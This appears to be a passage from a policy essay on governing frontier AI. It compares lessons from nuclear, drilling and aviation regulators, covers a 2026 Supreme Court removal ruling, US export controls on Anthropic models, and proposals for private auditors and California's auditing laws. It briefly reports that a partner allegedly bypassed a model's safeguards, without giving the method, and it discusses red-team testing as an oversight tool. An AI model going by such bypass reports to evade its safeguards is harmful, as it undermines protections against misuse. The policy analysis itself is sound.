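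The conflict became public in an argument over emergency cooling. If a pipe broke, a reactor needed a backup supply of water to keep its core from melting. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, the water did not reach the model core as it was supposed to. The commission issued interim rules and kept licensing plants. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted the rules were adequate.

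In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to another agency. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. It also thought that the NRC's five commissioners managed the agency poorly and that nobody was clearly in charge. It recommended replacing them with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, which would have reduced the agency's legal independence.

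### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and regulated the safety of their drilling. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

The national commission that investigated the explosion concluded that revenue had taken priority over safety for years. The agency had tried since the early 1990s to require oil companies to adopt a systematic plan for managing safety, but industry opposition helped keep such plans voluntary. Its staff had also fallen behind the technology. Before the explosion, the rig's crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the well wasn't sealed. The agency's rules neither required this test nor explained how to interpret it.

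Some of its inspectors had also accepted gifts from oil companies, according to the Interior Department's inspector general. Even honest inspectors would have had too much to do. A 2010 departmental review counted about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

The government split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue, and made the safety plans compulsory. The national commission had wanted more protection for the safety body, including a fixed term for its director and funding from industry fees. Congress did not adopt the fixed term.

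### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost control mainly because it depended on the company it regulated. It had long let manufacturers' employees help certify aircraft. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and this software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the Federal Aviation Administration knew this but didn't tell it. In a 2016 company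 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure.

Lack of information only partly explains the FAA's decisions. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened during that time.

In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA power to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf. Congress also banned managers from interfering with those employees, but let the FAA keep delegating work to them. Earlier that year, a panel appointed by the transport secretary had defended delegation as an effective system that the FAA could not easily replace.

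An AI regulator that lets developers run all the weapons tests would be in much the same position as the FAA. Its problem would be a lack of information and staff rather than a second mission, so splitting the agency, the remedy for the Atomic Energy Commission, would not help.

### Whether a president can dismiss the regulator

Legal independence is supposed to protect a regulator from politicians as well as from firms. For 90 years, US law let Congress create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving such a reason, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

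On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it. The majority thought independence could also make officials more subservient to Congress rather than accountable only to the public. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

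Suppose Congress created a commission that set minimum safety standards for frontier models and sued developers that broke them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court treats issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing on behalf of the government as executive power. So the president could probably dismiss the commissioners without cause, even just before a vote. Members of a body that only studied accidents and gave advice might still qualify for protection from removal, but the body could not compel developers to act.

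The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled in favour of Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. A new AI regulator would have no comparable history.

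Congress can still require the Senate to approve commissioners, set a minimum number of members for any decision, or require more than a simple majority. If four of five commissioners had to agree and three belonged to the president's party, at least one member of the other party would have to consent. The president could respond by dismissing members until too few remained to vote. That would block every model release if the law required the commission's approval, but would block none if developers could release models unless the commission objected.

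Congress also didn't take back the powers it had given these agencies. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) highlights Justice Neil Gorsuch's warning, in a concurring opinion, that "the President can effectively exercise all those powers too". This removes much of the separation between the regulator and the buyer of AI. A president who wanted the Pentagon to have a model without safeguards could dismiss a federal regulator who insisted on them.

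The ruling concerns the federal constitution, so it doesn't change who can dismiss a state official. Voters elect California's attorney general separately from the governor, who cannot dismiss him for suing a developer.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency, and the Commission formally decides whether to fine a developer or restrict a model. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which protects the office from a single member state but not from the Commission's other aims, such as helping European AI companies grow and keeping good trade relations with the United States. The office also has both staff who promote AI and staff who oversee its safety, so it combines duties that Congress separated in nuclear power.

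The EU AI Act has some safeguards against a regulator losing its independence or competence. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which makes it harder for officials to claim they didn't know. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but only if the Commission has imposed one, and a developer has no reason to complain about a decision to do nothing.

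### Staff and pay

The Commission reported in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, many of whom work on matters other than the safety of frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff that year and about £66 million in annual funding. The US institute that became CAISI was much smaller, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024.

These bodies also pay much less than developers. Britain's institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, and the main US civil service pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Some experts will accept lower pay to do public work, as the British institute's recruitment shows, but a regulator can't rely on this if it needs hundreds of experts.

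The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, has asked Congress to increase its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million (S&P Global, 2026). Most of its enforcement work concerns goods such as computer chips, but in June 2026 it also briefly regulated frontier models.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export requires a licence. The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department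 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for everyone. Law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

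Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He didn't explain what created this risk. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he cited a regulation on military intelligence in a defined set of countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also notes that he didn't identify any military use that the models made possible.

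The two sides gave different public explanations for the decision. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that the method could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method had exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also said the threat was overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

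The government also had not published a standard for deciding when a flaw in a model's safeguards justified withdrawing the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that CAISI was responsible for such assessments and that other departments had not done a review because "is informed" letters don't need one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. On 3 August, five senators were still asking what standards the administration used and how a company could challenge a restriction.

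The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but, as Spencer Fane points out, he defined no criteria for doing so.

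There is a case for giving an official this much discretion. If a method of bypassing safeguards really did help people carry out serious cyberattacks, a regulator that had to consult the public first would be far too slow, and a standard written in advance might not cover the method. The order also got results quickly, since Anthropic had a new safeguard within three weeks.

But other developers can't learn what to fix from an unexplained order. Without published reasons, it was also harder to rule out that Commerce acted to punish Anthropic. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. These facts don't prove that Commerce meant the order as punishment.

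The episode also put more pressure on companies to follow the government's voluntary framework for testing models before release. President Trump's order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licences under that framework. But Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow it. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

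These events show what a government may do when it has a strong power to stop a model and no safety law limits how it uses that power. They can't show how an independent regulator would behave, because the bureau is not one.

### Published reasons and judicial review

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but argues for a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The company later proposed judging a method of bypassing safeguards by four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Under this standard, the government would have had to address the claim that weaker models could do the same work. It could have published its conclusion without describing the bypass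 method.

Developers shouldn't write the standard alone, for the reasons Stigler gave. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, would let developers contribute evidence but leave the decision to the regulator. The regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle and could not lower the level of safety.

Courts can check whether an official followed the standard, but export law limits this review. The U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the usual public consultation requirements and from the main statute on judicial review. Companies can still raise constitutional objections or argue that an official lacked legal authority. One company sued on 23 June, partly over whether using a model through the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review calls the government's position a stretch, because users never receive the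 model's weights or code. The government withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit.

ARI proposes an emergency power that expires after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, so under this rule the government would have had to go to court by the same time on Monday or let the order lapse. A judge could have examined secret evidence in private. The order would have stayed in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period, so a slow court could have let a real danger return.

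Judicial review is less useful when a regulator does too little. Developers can afford to challenge an order that costs them millions, while people at risk from a model may not know about it or may lack the right to sue. A law could partly correct this by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons when it decides not to act on a serious warning.

### Fixed terms and separate funding

A fixed term helps when officials can expect to finish it. After *Slaughter*, Congress can still give the head of a federal AI regulator a seven-year term, but the president could probably end it at any time. Dismissing an official mid-term may attract more attention than replacing one without a fixed term, which may discourage a president politically but is not a legal barrier. States and other countries can still use fixed terms where their constitutions allow it.

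Separate funding makes it harder for a legislature to punish a regulator by cutting its budget. New York's levy on large developers works this way, and ARI wants federal examiners to have dedicated funding and the power to pay more than the normal civil service. But a regulator that relies on industry fees can become eager to keep the firms that pay them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator funded by the institutions it oversaw, competed with other regulators to supervise them. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to its supervision. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. A levy is safer when the law decides which regulator a developer must pay.

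Guaranteed funding doesn't help a regulator whose head refuses the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve instead of Congress's yearly budget, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, the acting head chosen by President Trump told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter.

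## Ways to combine contracts with regulation

A contract doesn't cover developers that don't sell to the government, while a federal regulator can lose its leaders or funding when a president disagrees with it. A government that uses both is less exposed to either problem. The World Bank's study of electricity distribution recommended using a contract and having a regulator administer it. Proposals for AI combine the two in other ways, and some would give part of the regulator's job to private companies.

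### RAND's four approaches

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to get developers to protect their models from theft, misuse and tampering. The researchers, from the think tank RAND, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as chemicals, nuclear power and health care. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They rated the approaches as follows:

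| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about how developers would probably behave. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on companies' actual security to conclude which kind of regime protects best, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers.

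The older regimes show how each approach can go wrong. US electricity companies didn't fully follow their industry's voluntary reliability standards, so the industry body asked for legal backing, which Congress provided in 2005. But regulators with legal powers also need enough staff to use them. The office that enforces health privacy law lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose substantially. The chemical security programme went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and the law behind it expired in 2023.

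### A law for every developer or a condition for sellers

RAND's two government-led approaches correspond closely to regulatory and contractual control:

| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new act of Congress | A White House budget office memo and a purchasing rule |
| Who runs it | A new institute in the Commerce Department | GSA |
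| How strict it is | Depends on the computing power used in training | Depends on the sensitivity of the data and the use |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and testers who try to break in | An accredited assessor that the developer chooses |
| Strongest sanction | Halting training or deployment | Withdrawing authorisation |

Under the proposed law, developers would report significant security incidents within 72 hours and summarise lesser ones, such as attempted intrusions, every quarter. A developer that failed an inspection would usually get 30 days to fix a critical fault, or 90 days for a moderate one. In the researchers' example, fines for critical violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, so a fine would reach $160 million after 30 more days. They suggest capping fines at 2% of annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $1 billion if its 2026 revenue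 reaches the $50.2 billion estimated earlier.

The authorisation plan would fill a gap in current purchasing rules. Agencies can use frontier models through government-approved cloud services, but the developer doesn't have to apply the same security controls in the laboratory where it builds the model. Someone could tamper with a model there before it reaches the approved cloud. Authorisation would cover the developer's own security, so it would reach further than most contract terms. It would last for a set period, such as two years, and any major change to the model would require a new assessment.

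Because the developer chooses the assessor, the plan has the same weakness as Gujarat's factory audits. It also relies on agencies to respect the assessor's findings. The existing federal programme for approving cloud services has been so slow that some agencies have used unapproved services.

Mitch and colleagues expect the law to set the highest standard, because a voluntary scheme that demands too much will drive developers away. But in their examples, the strictest requirement is in the authorisation plan. On RAND researchers' five-level scale of protection for model weights, the law would aim for roughly levels 3 and 4, while a developer would need level 5 to sell the government a model that handles secret data. The law's higher rating therefore depends largely on its wider coverage and stronger enforcement.

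### A safety review before purchase

The government could use a similar procedure to review safety as well as security. Before an agency could buy a model, the developer would have to show how it tested whether the model gives users help with weapons, and how it keeps AI agents within their limits. GSA could add this condition without waiting for Congress.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates why the office that wants the model shouldn't do the review. CAISI already tests models and could advise the agency, provided that someone outside the purchasing department had to approve any exception. Publishing the number of exceptions would make it harder for agencies to quietly ignore the reviews.

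The government could also use a purchasing condition to try out a requirement before writing it into law. If reviewers found after a year that a required test rarely distinguished safe models from dangerous ones, Congress could leave that test out of the law.

### Private regulators that developers must hire

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulator would get its authority partly from its contract with the developer and partly from the government, which could allow it to collect fines.

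They think legislators can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough. Industry standards bodies have more expertise, but voters can't remove their members, and many choices about AI are political. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make those choices, while private regulators would have a commercial reason to invest in better ways to test and monitor models.

Hadfield and Clark describe how this might work for biological weapons:

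1. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. An expert group decides which companies get a licence. Their tests must justify "high confidence" that terrorists and other non-state attackers can't use a model to get better at producing dangerous toxins.
3. Each developer chooses a licensed company, which tries to get past the model's safeguards.
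4. The expert group keeps evaluating the testing companies and makes its criteria more specific as it learns. A company that performs badly can lose its licence.

Developers could switch between private regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. The regulators aren't supposed to compete by being lenient, because to keep its licence, each must achieve the result the government requires.

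Letting developers choose a private regulator works only if the government can tell whether that regulator is achieving the required result. For self-driving cars, the government could compare accident rates. For biological weapons, a good regulator and a bad one might both go decades without a disaster, so developers could choose the cheaper or more lenient one without the government noticing the difference. New Zealand's builders could similarly choose cheaper or more lenient certifiers.

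The government could instead test the private regulators directly. It could, for example, give each one a model with 20 known ways around its safeguards. A regulator that found 18 would clearly be doing better than one that found 9, and the government wouldn't have to wait for an attack to learn this. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drones, in which officials would try to break into systems that a private regulator had approved. But a private regulator could do well on known weaknesses and still miss new ones.

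The small number of frontier developers would also make each private regulator dependent on a few clients. If six developers were split equally among three regulators, each regulator would lose half its income when one client left. Hadfield and Clark recognise that the market needs enough clients to support several regulators, and that developers must be able to switch easily. But easy switching would strengthen a developer's threat to leave. A government could assign developers to regulators at random, but this would remove much of the competition that is supposed to drive innovation.

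Regulatory markets might be more useful internationally, because one private regulator could hold licences in several countries and apply each country's targets. A developer then wouldn't need an entirely separate set of tests for each country. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every use of AI.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes that several private bodies compete under government oversight, but developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met a body's "heightened standard of care" would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to steal someone's savings, the victim could sue the criminal but generally not the developer. Civil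 rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

Ball would certify the company rather than each model, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. Certifying the company could also cover models that it uses only internally. A private body could also help rival developers share safety research, which might break competition law if they arranged it among themselves.

Whether a developer joins depends on how much it expects to pay in lawsuits. Suppose certification requires $50 million a year in extra safety work and fees. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost $80 million a year would join, but one that expects them to cost $20 million would not. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, the government has little to offer in return for better safety. A developer with too few assets to pay large claims also has less reason to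 want this protection.

Once a developer has joined, it has less reason to do more than the private body requires. Shavell expected the threat of lawsuits to push riskier firms beyond a moderate standard. Ball's plan would remove much of that threat for misuse, so a mistake in the standard would matter more. Victims might also receive nothing if the person who misused the model couldn't pay. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against private bodies lowering their standards to attract clients. A legislature could also limit the protection from lawsuits to, say, the first $1 billion of claims a year, so that the developer would still have a financial reason to prevent the largest disasters.

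### What California adopted

California has adopted a weaker version of these ideas. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that create a system for outside evaluation of AI, as CIO Dive reported.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and decide how to suspend organisations that perform badly. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay for its own assessment at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This stops auditors from charging extra for favourable reports, but a developer could still choose an auditor with a reputation for writing them.

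Regulatory markets depend on developers being required to buy regulatory services, but this law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. It also doesn't set a safety result for the organisations to achieve, since each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. According to a California Assembly committee paper, an earlier version would have given the state more control by creating a commission to set both minimum and more advanced standards. The final law does not include this commission.

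SB 813 also gives developers much less than Ball proposed. If someone sues a developer for harm, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit might help persuade a jury that the developer was careful, but the victim could still show that it wasn't. This keeps developers under pressure from liability, though fewer of them may join the scheme.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must create a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

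The two laws could become more important if other rules build on them. A California agency could refuse to buy a model until a designated organisation had assessed it, or the legislature could amend SB 53 to require assessments. By then the state would already have criteria for auditors and a way to remove bad ones.

### Who is proposing these systems

Several of these proposals come from people or organisations with an interest in the result. Clark works at Anthropic, which would choose its own private regulator under his plan. Ball wrote his paper while he was a fellow at Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of the California bill. He says his views are his own.

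Developers have also proposed rules directly. Anthropic called for a transparent process for blocking unsafe models, and OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once opposed, according to The Next Web. Besides any advantage over smaller rivals, large developers could benefit from a single federal law if it replaced stricter state ones.

Developers know things about their models that legislators need to learn, so their proposals deserve attention. Legislators can test a proposal by asking which of the developer's recent decisions it would have changed. If the proposal wouldn't have delayed a release, prompted an earlier report or required a safeguard that the company lacked, it mostly turns current practice into law.

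### A minimum for everyone and more for sensitive uses

A government could combine the strongest parts of these systems without relying on developers to volunteer. The following invented design deals with the theft of model weights and has three parts:

- **A statute** requires every frontier developer to meet a minimum level of security, keep records of who opens its weights, stop any theft it detects, and report it within 72 hours.
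- **A regulator** chooses the auditors, pays them from a levy on developers, and can order changes or restrict a model.
- **Government contracts** demand more when a model handles secret data. A defence ministry, for example, might require the highest level of security and notice of any theft within 24 hours.

The statute makes the stricter contract easier to accept. Suppose the highest level of security costs a developer $400 million, and defence work would bring it $150 million in profit before that cost. Without the statute, the developer would lose $250 million by signing. If the statute already requires $300 million of the spending, the contract adds only $100 million, so the developer gains $50 million by signing. The contract also lets the legislature set a moderate minimum, because the statute doesn't have to make every developer secure enough for military secrets.

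Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer's monitoring software shows an employee's account copying a model's weights to an unknown server. The ministry uses a modified version of that model.

| Time | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Developer | Blocks the account, cuts the connection and saves the records |
| By Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Developer | Tells the ministry |
| Tuesday | Ministry | Moves its secret work to a second supplier and checks its own version |
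| By Thursday, 9 a.m. | Developer | Tells the regulator |
| Friday | Regulator | Sends inspectors, orders repairs and warns other developers |
| Within 30 days | Regulator | Checks the repairs and decides on a penalty |
| After the regulator's check | Ministry | Decides whether to keep the contract |

The developer has to act first because nobody else can see the theft of model weights. A regulator's order can't bring back weights stolen days earlier, so the statutory duty to stop a theft immediately matters more than either reporting deadline.

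Under this timetable, however, the ministry may learn of the theft two days before the regulator does, and may prefer to keep quiet about a problem with its own supplier. Meanwhile, the thief could use the same method on another developer. The simplest solution is for the developer to send one report to both bodies by the earlier deadline.

### Where the duties could conflict

If the ministry classifies details of the theft, the developer might break the law by reporting them to the regulator. The regulator therefore needs some staff with security clearances, and the statute should bar contracts from limiting what a developer tells them.

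The repair could also cause a conflict. The regulator might order the developer to replace the model's safeguards immediately, because the thief may now be able to study them to find ways around them. But the ministry's contract might require 30 days' notice of changes, as the GSA clause normally does. The contract should therefore say that obeying the regulator is never a breach.

A conflict is harder to resolve if the regulator wants to suspend a model the ministry is using in a military operation. Turning it off could endanger soldiers, but a general exemption for the military would let the ministry ignore the regulator whenever compliance was inconvenient. The statute could allow a short exemption for one system at a time, with written reasons that a legislative committee could review in secret. In the United States, the president could probably settle such a dispute by dismissing a federal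 regulator, while a state regulator may have little power over military systems.

The statute could also prevent some disputes like Anthropic's. If it prohibited a use by the government as well as by private customers, a contract for "all lawful uses" would not allow that use. Congress would also need to bar agencies from excluding a company as a supply-chain risk for following the statute.

A developer has more reason to hide a theft if it expects that reporting it would lead to both a fine from the regulator and the loss of its government contract. To encourage reporting, the contract could impose a small penalty for a theft that the developer reports promptly and a much larger one for a theft that it conceals.

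### When each body waits for the other

The ministry might wait for the regulator's findings before ending the contract, because a court could later rule that the ministry lacked good cause. The regulator might wait for the ministry's technical report, since the ministry knows its own systems better. While they wait, the developer could keep using the weak security that allowed the theft.

Routine inspections have the same problem. In the earlier example, two bodies that each had a 25% chance of noticing missing safety work had a 44% chance between them. If the ministry only reads the regulator's audit, the chance stays at 25%. If both bodies inspect less because each expects the other to do the work, and each one's chance falls to 15%, the combined chance is about 28%. That is only slightly better than the 25% chance one body would have had alone, although the government is paying for two.

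Giving the ministry and the regulator separate deadlines would help. The ministry could have 48 hours to decide whether to suspend its own use of the model, regardless of what the regulator does. The regulator could have ten days to issue an order or publish its reasons for not issuing one. They could also divide inspections, with the regulator examining the developer's laboratory while the ministry tests the version it bought. Each could repeat a small random sample of the other's checks.
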